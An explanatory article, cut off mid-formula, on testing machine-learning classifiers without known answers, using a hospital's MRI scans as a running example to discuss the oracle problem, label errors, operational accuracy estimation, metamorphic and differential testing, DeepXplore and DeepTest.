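# Testing machine-learning models without known answers: finding failures and predicting accuracy

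## What it means for a machine-learning test to have no known answer

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the right ones. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. People mostly want such models for questions they cannot yet answer themselves, such as whether a growth is malignant or whether a borrower will repay, so testers often have no right answers to compare the outputs with. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Some testers respond by searching for inputs on which the model goes wrong, using clues that do not require the right answer. Others try to predict how often the model will be right on the inputs it meets in use, while collecting as few right answers as possible.

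### A hospital with 10,000 scans

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that is about to adopt a neural network for reading MRI images. A foreign provider trained the network on proprietary data, so the hospital has to find out how well it works on local patients and equipment. Images are easy to collect, but finding out what they show takes specialists, laboratory tests and sometimes a biopsy. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 scans of its own and a confirmed diagnosis for only a few of them.

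The model here is the trained classifier, which takes a scan and outputs "malignant" or "benign". A label is the answer recorded as correct for a scan, in this case the diagnosis. Before selling the model, the provider would have kept some of its labelled scans out of training, as a test set, and counted how many the model got right. The share it got right is its accuracy. If the model was right on 4,720 of 5,000 test scans, its accuracy was 94.4%.

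The network also produces a probability for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest probability. If it gives 0.97 to "benign" and 0.03 to "malignant", the answer is "benign" with a confidence score of 0.97. The score is not a substitute for a diagnosis, because it comes from the same model whose quality is in doubt. Li and colleagues found that a sampling method built on confidence scores worked very well when the model suited the new data and much worse when it did not, which is the case the hospital is worried about.

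The model's 94.4% accuracy on the provider's test set may not carry over to the hospital. Suppose the model is right on 96% of scans from one make of scanner and 80% from another. The provider's test set held 4,500 scans of the first make and 500 of the second, which gives 4,320 + 400 = 4,720 correct answers. The hospital's 10,000 scans include 3,000 of the first make and 7,000 of the second, so the model gets 2,880 + 5,600 = 8,480 right, an accuracy of 84.8%. The model is the same in both places, but the mix of inputs differs. Such a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Real shifts can be worse, since the hospital may own a scanner that appears nowhere in the provider's data.

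Held-out test sets do have labels, and the provider needed them to compute the 94.4%. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, suggest that there is arguably no oracle problem while a team trains and evaluates a model of this type, because the dataset defines the right output. The problem returns with unseen data, such as the hospital's own scans, which have no labels.

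The word "testing" adds to the confusion. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) point out in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that two research communities use it differently. Machine-learning researchers mean estimating a model's accuracy on validation and test data during development, while software testers also include robustness, reliability and efficiency, and often test the model as part of a larger system. A machine-learning researcher who hears that testing has no oracle will therefore reasonably reply that the test set provides one.

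### Oracles, and programs without one

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1981, Howden defined an oracle as an external mechanism for checking whether test output is correct, according to the software-testing blog DevelopSense, which reproduces the definition. It could be a table, hand-calculated values, a simulation or an informal description of what the program should do.

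Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The function may be partial, meaning that it returns no verdict for some records. They also define a "ground truth" oracle, which covers every case and is always right, but concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Real oracles fall short of it in soundness, completeness or both. An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. A radiologist checking a model's labels is not a sound oracle if she approves a "benign" label on a malignant scan, and not a complete one if she overrules a correct label.

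In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if finding the right output is too difficult in practice. She and Martin Davis had observed in 1981 that nobody would need to write such programs if the correct answers were known. Machine-learning models fit that description closely, and researchers were calling them non-testable by 2007. The name is slightly too strong, because, as Weyuker also remarked, a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine of 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle. Checks like this are called partial oracles, and much of the search for failing inputs depends on them.

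Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the information the oracle uses to judge an output. The largest group, 317, relies on a formal specification. Another 245 derive an oracle from another artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 use implicit knowledge that holds for almost any software, such as that a crash is a fault. Little of this helps the hospital, because nobody has a formal specification of malignancy in terms of pixels and misreading a scan does not crash the program. A second vendor's classifier could serve as a comparison, but Marijan and Gotlieb caution that separate implementations can share the same errors.

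When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to judge the output, and only 56 of the 694 publications aim to reduce that work. More recently, researchers have turned to language models, which can write an oracle for a program or act as one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a systematic review of 83 studies, classifies these oracles by the source of their authority, meaning where the correctness of a verdict ultimately comes from. If the hospital considered using an AI system to label its scans, it would have to ask where the correctness of those labels came from.

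### Why the answers are missing

Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of the field, give two definitions that help to locate the trouble. The correctness of a model h is the probability that it gives the true answer on future data:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

Here D is the distribution of future inputs, h(x) is the model's answer and c(x) the true one. What a tester can compute is the empirical correctness, the share of m test inputs on which the model's answer matches the recorded label y:

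Ê(h) = (1/m) × (the number of test inputs for which h(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

A model's accuracy on a labeled test set is a good estimate of its accuracy on future inputs only if the test inputs resemble the future ones and the labels are correct. Either condition can fail, and even when both hold, someone has to supply the labels.

Anyone can define a correct output for a sorting program and have a computer check it, but nobody can write down c, the function from pixels to malignancy. If somebody could, the hospital would run that function instead of the model. Marijan and Gotlieb attribute the difficulty to the probabilistic and changing behaviour of machine-learning systems, whose expected outputs nobody can specify in advance. That behaviour seems to me a separate matter, because a classifier with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer to the same scan every time, and its tester still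 has no way to specify the correct answer.

A biopsy can settle a single case even when nobody knows the function, but labelling many cases takes time and money. If a specialist needed half an hour per scan, 10,000 scans would take 5,000 hours, or between two and three years of one person's working time, before any laboratory work. Some labels cannot be obtained sooner by spending more, as when a lender has to wait for a loan to fall due. Zhang and colleagues note that companies in other industries usually buy manual labels from outside firms, which can be expensive.

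The hospital also can't rely on the diagnoses it already has. Doctors order biopsies for patients who look ill, so the diagnosed scans will include a larger share of suspicious cases than the thousands of undiagnosed ones, and the model's accuracy on them may be quite different from its accuracy overall.

Finally, a label may exist and be wrong. Suppose the hospital uses a radiologist's reading instead of a biopsy, and 5% of these readings are wrong. If a model is right on 95% of patients and its mistakes are independent of the radiologist's, the two agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025) and, because there are only two possible answers, when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). The model's measured accuracy is therefore 90.5%, although its true accuracy is 95%. Measured accuracy can also be too high. If the model learned from readings with the same kinds of mistakes, and errs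 on exactly the scans that the radiologist misreads, it will score 100%.

### Faulty labels in a standard test set

Liem and Panichella looked for wrong labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used as a standard test of image classifiers. They used the 50,000 validation images from its 2012 competition, each with one of a thousand possible labels. To check these labels, they borrowed from differential testing, in which a tester gives the same input to several programs and looks for disagreement. If several good models all disagree with a label in a consistent way, the label may be wrong.

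Liem and Panichella ran four well-known networks, each of which had the recorded label among its five most probable answers for over 90% of the images. For 2,269 images, or 4.5%, none of the four had the recorded label in its top five. They then measured how widely each model had spread its probability over the thousand classes, using Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and 1 bit when it splits it evenly between two, and it rises as the spread widens.

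High entropy in all four models suggests that the image shows no clear object. In one image labelled "kneepad", the standard cropping step had cut out the kneepad, so the networks received a white patch. Low entropy in all four models, when they also agree on the answer, suggests that something other than the labelled object dominates the picture. For example, all four answered "baseball" with full confidence for an image labelled "bucket". For "velvet", which is more a material than an object, all four models missed the label on 18 of the 50 images.

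Other errors came from the list of classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and the four models together answered "notebook" for an image labelled "laptop" 114 times, more than any other confusion. To find such overlaps, Liem and Panichella looked up the class names in WordNet, a database of word meanings, which returned 11 pairs of supposed synonyms. A person still has to check the pairs, because they also include "harp" with "harmonica" and "corn" with "acorn".

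The 2,269 images are candidates for inspection, and some will be correctly labelled images that the models got wrong. A more serious problem is that models trained on ImageNet's labels can reproduce its errors, and comparing their predictions with the labels then doesn't reveal those errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger effort, re-annotated the validation set and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, or roughly 6,000 images. Even if all 2,269 candidates were mislabelled, more than 3,500 wrong labels would be on images where at least one of the four networks had ranked the recorded label in its top five.

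Volkov and colleagues also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and 3.8% show nothing from any of the listed classes. The right label for such images is partly a matter of convention. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compares earlier rounds of correction, cites an estimate of about 20% label error from one of them, and identifies images on which the correctors disagreed. I would not put much weight on any single percentage, but all of them are large compared with the one or two points that often separate competing models.

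ImageNet's labels came from crowd workers looking at everyday photographs, and a hospital's diagnoses may be more or less accurate than those labels. The hospital will not find out by running more tests of the model. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of a benchmark for AI agents, argues more generally that every test run uses the oracle but none tests it, so the oracle's faults stay hidden. The study's remedy is to plant faults in the oracle deliberately and see which are detected.

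### What researchers were testing in 2019

The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers 144 papers collected up to June 2019, so it is still a useful overview but leaves out later work. It defines machine-learning testing as any activity designed to reveal bugs, where a bug is any imperfection that makes a system's behaviour differ from what its users require. It sorts the papers by where the bug may be, what requirement it violates and how the tester looks for it.

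A bug may be in the data, in the developers' learning program, or in the framework, the software library underneath. For the hospital, a training set with no scans from its make of scanner would be a bug in the data. The requirements include correctness, robustness to disturbed inputs, security, privacy, efficiency, fairness, interpretability and what the survey calls model relevance, roughly whether the model is more complex than its data justify. In the offline stage, before release, testers sample or generate inputs, find an oracle, run the tests and judge how good the tests were. Developers then repair what they can. In the online stage that follows, testers monitor the system in use or compare two versions on live users. Zhang and colleagues include this stage because test data usually don't fully represent future data.

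Of the 144 papers, 119 tested supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, as the hospital's did. Only three dealt with unsupervised learning and one with reinforcement learning, though searches for reinforcement learning returned more hits than searches for supervised learning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervised learning gets more attention partly because labels make it easier to judge whether a testing method works. Correctness was the subject of 38.7% of the papers, robustness and security of 26.8%, and fairness of 12.0%. Most experiments used only one or two datasets, and image classification was the usual task. Little of the work dealt with systems already in use.

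The share for correctness excludes papers on the ordinary validation of model performance, such as those on cross-validation or on measures like precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues left these out because they considered the subject old and thoroughly studied. The survey therefore mostly covers methods for exposing faults, and it offers much less to a tester who wants to know how often a model will be right. The older methods address that question, but they require labelled data that represent future use, which the hospital does not have.

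## Choosing between finding failures and predicting accuracy

Before choosing which inputs to label, a tester has to decide whether the labels are for finding failures or predicting accuracy. Suppose the hospital has a labelling budget of 200, meaning it can afford diagnoses for 200 of its 10,000 scans. The model misreads 1,520 of the scans, which are its failures, but nobody at the hospital knows this. If the tester picks 200 scans at random, about 30 will be failures, and the tester can report an accuracy of about 85%. If the tester instead picks the 200 scans with the lowest confidence scores, perhaps 90 will be failures. The hospital then has three times as many mistakes to learn from, but it can't use the model's 55% accuracy on those scans to estimate its accuracy on the other 9,800.

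Failure search means looking for inputs that the model gets wrong. Accuracy prediction means estimating the model's operational accuracy, which is the share of inputs it will get right in use.

### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers argued about this choice long before neural networks were common. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing from operational testing. A debug tester looks for bugs where they seem likely, for example by trying extreme inputs, so that developers can remove them. An operational tester draws inputs at the frequencies they have in real use and waits for failures. Most testers trusted debug testing, and only a small minority of companies simulated normal use, but Frankl and colleagues found the evidence on both sides inconclusive.

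Earlier comparisons had mostly asked which method was likelier to find at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues asked how often the program would fail in use after developers had fixed everything the tests revealed. In their model, failing inputs fall into separate groups, and one fix removes one whole group. Let qᵢ be the probability that an input from ordinary use falls in group i, and dᵢ the probability that a debug test does. The group goes on causing failures unless one of the T tests hits it, so the expected failure probability after testing is

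debug testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

operational testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

Suppose a program has two faults, a common one that makes it fail on 1% of ordinary inputs and a rare one that makes it fail on 0.01%. The debug tester suspects the wrong part of the program, so each debug test has a 5% chance of hitting the rare fault and only a 0.5% chance of hitting the common one. After 100 tests, the debug tester has a 99.7% chance of having seen a failure, compared with 64% for the operational tester. Yet the program's expected failure probability is 0.61% after debug testing and 0.38% after operational testing, because the debug tester is more likely to have missed the common fault. If the debug tester had a better hunch, and each test had a 3% chance of hitting the common fault, debug testing would instead leave the lower failure probability, about 0.05%.

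Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's nightmare" for the case where the tester keeps finding bugs but users hardly notice the difference. In their model, debug testing is sure to produce the more reliable program if it hits every group of failures more often than ordinary use does. Otherwise, which method is better can depend on the number of tests. In one of their examples, with 20 groups of failures, debug testing produced a slightly more reliable program after 400 tests, and the two methods were equal at about 1,318. After 10,000 tests, the debug-tested program failed almost three times as often as the other.

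If a program fails very rarely, operational tests will hardly ever find a failure, and only debug testing offers some hope of improving it further. But debug testing cannot show how reliable the program has become, because its inputs do not occur with the same frequencies as in real use.

The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that every fix works without breaking anything else. It also measures a failure's importance only by its frequency, so a missed tumour counts the same as an equally frequent false alarm. The assumption about fixes is the hardest to apply to machine learning, because developers usually repair a trained model by training it further, which changes its answers on many inputs at once and can make some correct answers wrong.

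### Describing ordinary use

Operational testing needs a quantitative description of how people will use a system, which Musa (1993) called an operational profile in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. In practice, it is a list of the system's tasks with the probability of each. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a call-forwarding service, adapted from a project at AT&T. The testers had 500 test cases to divide among the service's tasks, and they assigned 85 of them (17%) to processing fax calls.

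*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) illustrates the benefit of testing in proportion to use with a system in which 90% of runs use operation A and 10% use operation B. Each operation has ten faults, and developers have ten hours to find and fix faults, at one an hour. If they split the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, which gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults weighted by use. If they spend nine hours on A and one on B, the figure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. But spending all ten hours on A would give 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the example supports concentrating on A more than dividing time in proportion to use. A better reason for proportional testing is that the share of tests that fail then estimates the share of uses that will fail.

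Frankl and colleagues say that a profile covering every possible input is usually far too detailed to obtain, and that even a rough one takes considerable work. But the 10,000 scans the hospital has collected are already a sample of its use, so it does not have to list every kind of scan and guess how common each is. Inputs collected this way, mostly without labels, form an operational dataset. The scans represent future use only if the hospital collected them in much the same way as the model will receive them.

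### Does a network have to be tested in context?

Li and colleagues, who described the hospital's problem, argue that debug testing is poorly suited to neural networks and that a test of a network has to be statistical, holistic and operational.

The test has to be statistical because a network is only meant to be probably right on most inputs. Developers even accept some mistakes on the training examples, since a network that fits all of them tends to do worse on new ones. One misread scan is therefore not proof of a defect the way one wrong total from an accounting program would be. One overall average is still not enough, because a hospital that saw only the 84.8% average would not know that the model does much worse on one make of scanner.

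Li and colleagues' strongest claim is that testing a network is meaningless without regard to where people will use it. They base this on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Roughly, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose two scans are not in the training data and each is either malignant or benign. If all four possible pairs of diagnoses are equally likely, any pair of predictions will be entirely right for one of them, half right for two and entirely wrong for one. The average is one correct prediction out of two, whatever the algorithm learned in training.

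The theorem is too weak to support Li and colleagues' conclusion. Its average gives equal weight to worlds where new tumours look like the old ones and worlds where they look nothing like them, but the hospital has no reason to weight these equally. Tumours in one country resemble tumours in another, so the provider's figure of 94.4% was some evidence about the model, even though it was almost ten points too high. The theorem also compares learning algorithms across all problems, whereas the hospital has one trained model and one problem.

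An oracle independent of context can still make sense, contrary to what Li and colleagues suggest. If a biopsy finds cancer, "benign" is the wrong answer in every hospital. Such patients are more common in some hospitals than in others, which is reason enough to test the model on local data. The example of the two makes of scanner shows the need for local testing without any theorem.

Li and colleagues also list three reasons for using debug testing on ordinary software, and argue that none applies to neural networks. The first is the belief that software should be correct in all contexts, which nobody expects of a classifier. The second is that testers often lack a precise operational profile, and a good operational dataset does help with that. The third is that some systems must be so reliable that testers have to find even rare bugs. This reason seems to apply to neural networks too, since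 Li and colleagues themselves mention medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as applications.

*Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for predicting a model's accuracy on new data from few new labels. It says the advantage of predicting accuracy is "taking the operational context into account, unlike with the adversarial example based methods". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The contrast is fair for such inputs, since a scan with specially altered pixels may never reach the hospital, but it doesn't apply to failure search in general. A tester who searches the hospital's own 10,000 scans for likely misreadings also takes the context into account.

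### Repair and attack

Li and colleagues use "holistic" to mean that a tester has to judge the network as a whole. They argue that nobody can explain a network's individual answers by looking at its neurons, so one failing input is hardly any help in debugging it. This is a good objection to traditional debugging, in which a programmer traces a failure to a faulty line. But developers can repair a model without explaining it, by adding labelled failures to the original training data and training the model a little further. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to test deep neural networks with few labels, cites several papers in which researchers used the failures that testers had found to repair models this way.

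Adding a single misread scan to many thousands of training scans will probably change the model little. A collection of failures is more useful. If 70 of the hospital's 90 failures came from one make of scanner, and that make accounted for far fewer than 70% of the scans examined, the provider would know to gather more training data from that make. In the meantime, the hospital could stop using the model on that make's scans. Neither step requires understanding the model's neurons. Retraining produces a different model, so the hospital would then need a new accuracy estimate, based on scans the provider had not used for the repair.

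Failure search also matters when someone wants the model to fail. Operational accuracy is an average over inputs as they ordinarily arrive, but an attacker can choose inputs. Suppose a lender's model is right about 99.9% of ordinary applications, but a fraudster discovers a false entry that always leads to approval. The fraudster will use it in every application, and the model will wrongly approve them all, even though the 99.9% figure was correct for ordinary applications.

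A tester can include some attacks in the operational conditions. Li and colleagues did this for two networks that steer a car from camera images, covering parts of the images with small rectangles to simulate an attacker blocking part of the camera. One network's score, measured as one minus the mean squared steering error, fell from 91.8% to 83.5%, and the other's fell from 90.4% to 88.3%. The lower scores are averages over a set of blocked images, but a capable attacker would look for the obstruction that did the most damage. A tester would use failure search to find that obstruction before the attacker does.

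### Four goals for the same labels

In their survey, Hu and colleagues divide the field into four goals. They call failure search "fault detection" and accuracy prediction "performance estimation". For each goal, the tester starts with unlabelled inputs, at least one model and a labelling budget, but the goals differ in which inputs are best to label.

| Goal | The best inputs to label | The hospital's question | Papers in the survey | Papers in the updated list |
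|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Those the model gets wrong | Which scans does the model misread? | 47 | 57 |
| Model retraining | Those that most improve the model after further training | Which scans should the provider train on? | 20 | 22 |
| Model selection | Those that reveal which of several models is best | Which vendor's model should we buy? | 3 | 4 |
| Performance estimation | Those on which accuracy is closest to accuracy on the whole set | How often will the model be right here? | 33 | 54 |

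The survey covers 90 papers, some of which count towards more than one goal. The updated list that Hu and colleagues keep online has 128. Performance estimation gained 21 papers and fault detection gained ten, so the two goals now have almost the same number.

One batch of labels rarely works well for both finding failures and estimating accuracy, because the two tasks use different criteria for selecting inputs. A tester who has searched for failures can still estimate accuracy from the same labels if every input had a known, nonzero chance of selection, by correcting for those chances. This correction is impossible if the tester labeled only the 200 scans on which the model was least confident, because the other scans had no chance of selection.

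Finding out which of two models is more accurate can take fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either one. If two vendors' classifiers disagree on 600 of the 10,000 scans, the hospital only needs labels for those 600 to compare them, because the classifiers are either both right or both wrong on the other 9,400. The hospital still wouldn't know whether either classifier was good enough to use.

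The hospital has been offered only one model and must accept or refuse it, so it needs to predict the model's accuracy. The provider owns the training data, so the hospital probably can't retrain the model itself, and a list of failures is worth paying for mainly if the provider agrees to act on it. While the provider's own testers are still improving the model, they have good reason to search for failures first, and to switch to accuracy prediction when they have a version they might release.

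### Writing down the operational conditions

An accuracy figure applies to particular inputs, so the tester should write down which ones before paying for labels.

The description starts with the unit of use. Musa counts failures per "natural unit", such as a telephone call or a transaction. The hospital could count scans or patients, and the results may differ a lot. If the model is right on 95% of scans, each patient has three scans, and the errors are independent, the model reads all three correctly for 0.95³ = 85.7% of patients.

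The next step is to define the population. Musa and Williams advise listing everyone and everything that can start an operation, including administrators and other computer systems. Making such a list might remind the hospital of follow-up scans of patients already in treatment or scans sent by a smaller clinic. These belong in the operational dataset only if the model will receive them.

The period an accuracy estimate covers matters because conditions of use change even when the model does not. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems, reports that models that had passed validation later performed materially differently within the same institution, although nobody had changed their parameters, input features or intended use. An estimate from last year's scans predicts accuracy on next year's only if workflows, record-keeping and equipment stay much the same.

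The tester should also specify which subgroups need separate figures. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, compares results from controlled validation with results from clinical use. Sensitivity, the share of actual bleeds that the software detects, was 0.077 lower in clinical use for commercial products and 0.134 lower for epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. These are averages across studies, so some of the gap may come from differences between the patients or the studies. Still, a hospital that measured only overall sensitivity would have missed the larger drop for epidural bleeds.

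Finally, the description has to specify the standard for judging whether an answer is correct. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) found that a tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration often disagreed with radiologists' reports at Massachusetts General Hospital. Whether each disagreement counts as a failure of the tool depends on whether the standard is the radiologist's report or something else, such as a biopsy.

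The hospital's description might therefore specify one answer per patient, for adults having a first MRI at either of its two sites between January and June, with separate figures for each make of scanner. An answer would count as correct if it matched the biopsy result or, for patients without a biopsy, the diagnosis after a year of follow-up.

*Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, a 2025 study, evaluated a language model that read the conclusions of radiologists' reports and recorded whether they diagnosed a blood clot in the lungs. After deployment, the researchers checked 200 records from its use, 100 with a clot and 100 without. The model identified all 100 clots. Its specificity, the share of clot-free records it classified correctly, was about 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.98). This was slightly lower than before deployment, but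 the interval is wide enough that some or all of the drop may be due to chance.

The model classified about 97% of these 200 records correctly, but the sample was designed to be half positive. If only 5% of reports in daily use diagnosed a clot, then out of 1,000 reports the model would correctly flag all 50 that did and wrongly flag 57 of the other 950. Its operational accuracy would be 94.3%, and more than half of the reports it flagged would be false alarms, compared with about 6% of those it flagged in the sample.

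## Searching for failing inputs without labels

The hospital's tester can start looking for misread scans before paying for any diagnoses. When a model gives two answers that contradict each other, or two models disagree about the same scan, at least one answer must be wrong. Checks for such contradictions are called partial oracles, and researchers have written programs that keep altering an input until a contradiction appears.

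### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's output must respond to a particular change in its input. T.Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed testing with such rules in 1998. A common example is the identity sin(π − x) = sin x. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.234 can run a sine program on 1.234 and then on π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong. Rules can also take forms other than equations. For example, adding a price limit to a search for hotels in Sydney should return a subset of the original results.

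For the hospital, a useful relation is that rotating a scan by two degrees should not change the diagnosis. If the model classifies the original as benign and the rotated copy as malignant, one of the answers is wrong. The tester still needs a label to find out which, and the model may have been right about the original, which is the scan the doctor would see.

A model can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. A program that returns zero for every input passes the sine test, and a model that answers "benign" for every scan passes every rotation test. A model that overlooks one kind of tumour will probably overlook it at any angle. Choosing a relation that does not hold can also cause false alarms. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so the model should change its answer.

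### Comparing several models

Liem and Panichella used differential testing to find doubtful labels in ImageNet. The method can also expose doubtful answers from the models themselves, but it may miss mistakes that the models share.

Suppose a second vendor's classifier misreads 1,480 of the hospital's 10,000 scans, while the first misreads 1,520. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same 225 or so scans. They would disagree on 2,550, including 1,295 of the first model's 1,520 failures. If they were just as accurate but shared 1,200 mistakes, they would disagree on only 600 scans, including 320 of the first model's failures.

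In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 independently written versions of one program. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, separate versions often contained similar errors, so extra versions may give an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. If two versions each fail on 1% of inputs, they would fail together on one input in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but on one in 200 if half of each version's failures were shared.

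Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most critical software requires. The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Versions written by the same language model seem even less likely to fail independently than versions written by different people. A similar worry arises when one language model judges another's answers.

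### How DeepXplore searches

Waiting for models to disagree on ordinary inputs can take a long time. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, described a program that changes inputs until the models disagree. It also tries to exercise as many of a network's neurons as possible. A neuron is a small unit that combines the numbers it receives from other neurons into a single output. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of tests T is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

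NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons)

The formula in the paper has "for all" where this one has "for at least one", but the accompanying description makes the meaning clear.

Applied to several scan classifiers, the procedure would run as follows.

1. Take an unlabelled scan, the seed, on which all the classifiers give the same answer c, and pick one classifier j at random.
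2. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and compute the joint objective Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x). Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that classifier k gives to answer c, and fₙ(x) is the output of the neuron.
3. Compute the gradient of this objective with respect to the scan. For each pixel, the gradient tells how fast the objective would rise if the pixel's value increased slightly.
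4. Adjust the gradient to satisfy the domain constraints, which are rules about what changes are realistic.
5. Add the adjusted gradient, multiplied by a step size s, to the scan. If the classifiers still agree, go back to step 2.
6. When classifier j gives a different answer from the others, save the altered scan and record which neurons it activated. Stop if neuron coverage has reached the target, and otherwise start again with another seed.

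Suppose three classifiers give "benign" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the program has picked the third. With λ₁ = 1, the part of the objective that measures disagreement is 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.95. If a few steps change the probabilities to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.45, it rises to 1.25 and the third classifier now predicts "malignant". The weight λ₁ sets how strongly the search favors lowering the third classifier's probability, and λ₂ sets how strongly it favors activating new neurons. Like training, the method follows gradients, but it changes the input instead of the network.

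Without domain constraints, the search could produce meaningless noise. For images, Pei and colleagues allowed one of three changes: making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding small black spots like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the program could add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions. It could not remove entries or change the code, so the altered app should still work.

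Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks, and started from 2,000 seeds for each network.

| Task | Disagreements found per network | Score on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 | 98.3% to 99.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 | 92.6% to 96.4% (right answer in the top five) |
| Steering a car | 1,720 to 1,930 | 99.91% to 99.96% (one minus mean squared error) |
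| Malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 | 96.2% to 96.5% |
| Malicious Android apps | 2,000 | 92.7% to 98.6% |

On average, the program took less than a second on a laptop to find an input that caused a disagreement. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. These results show how easy it was to make networks of that time disagree, but they don't count each network's confirmed mistakes, since nobody labelled all the altered inputs.

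Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, but they consider this a minor problem because developers mostly build and train networks independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence, and it is even weaker here because the three digit networks learned from the same 60,000 images. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues compared a digit network with a variant whose training set differed by one image. The search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. Networks this similar will usually misread the same digits, so comparing them reveals almost none of these errors.

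### How DeepTest alters road scenes

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used a metamorphic relation instead of a second model. It tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Each network used images from a car's camera to choose a steering angle. DeepTest altered the images in nine ways: changing brightness, changing contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating, blurring, adding fog and adding rain.

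To search for combinations of transformations, the program applies two at random to a seed image and keeps the result if it activates neurons that no earlier image did. It then alters the new image further, trying the successful transformations first, and gives up on an image after a set number of failed attempts. For the image-processing part of Chauffeur, the network in third place, this search raised neuron coverage from 46% to 88%.

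A car should steer in much the same way when light fog appears, but there is seldom one exact right angle. Tian and colleagues therefore accepted a network's answer on an altered image if

(human driver's angle − network's angle)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. They scaled the angles so that 1 stands for the car's maximum of 25 degrees. With an MSE of 0.06 and λ = 5, the network's answer can differ from the driver's by √0.3 ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees, before the program reports an error.

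The driver's steering angle is a label, so DeepTest still needs labels, but it uses each one for several tests. If the hospital had diagnoses for 200 scans and altered each scan in ten harmless ways, it would have 2,000 tests.

Large rotations can change the correct steering angle. To avoid false alarms, Tian and colleagues counted errors for a simple transformation only if the network's average error under it stayed within ε of its average error on the originals. This filter can hide a real weakness, because if a network handles every slightly rotated image badly, its average error rises and the filter excludes the rotation.

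With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from the guided search and 330 from simple transformations. Tian and colleagues looked through them and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they describe this check as subjective. The totals depend heavily on the thresholds. For simple transformations, the count ranged from 29,649 with the loosest thresholds to zero with the strictest.

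### Adversarial examples and retraining

An attacker who can compute a model's gradients does not need fog or rain, because a change too small to notice may be enough. The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest of these attacks, uses the formula

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

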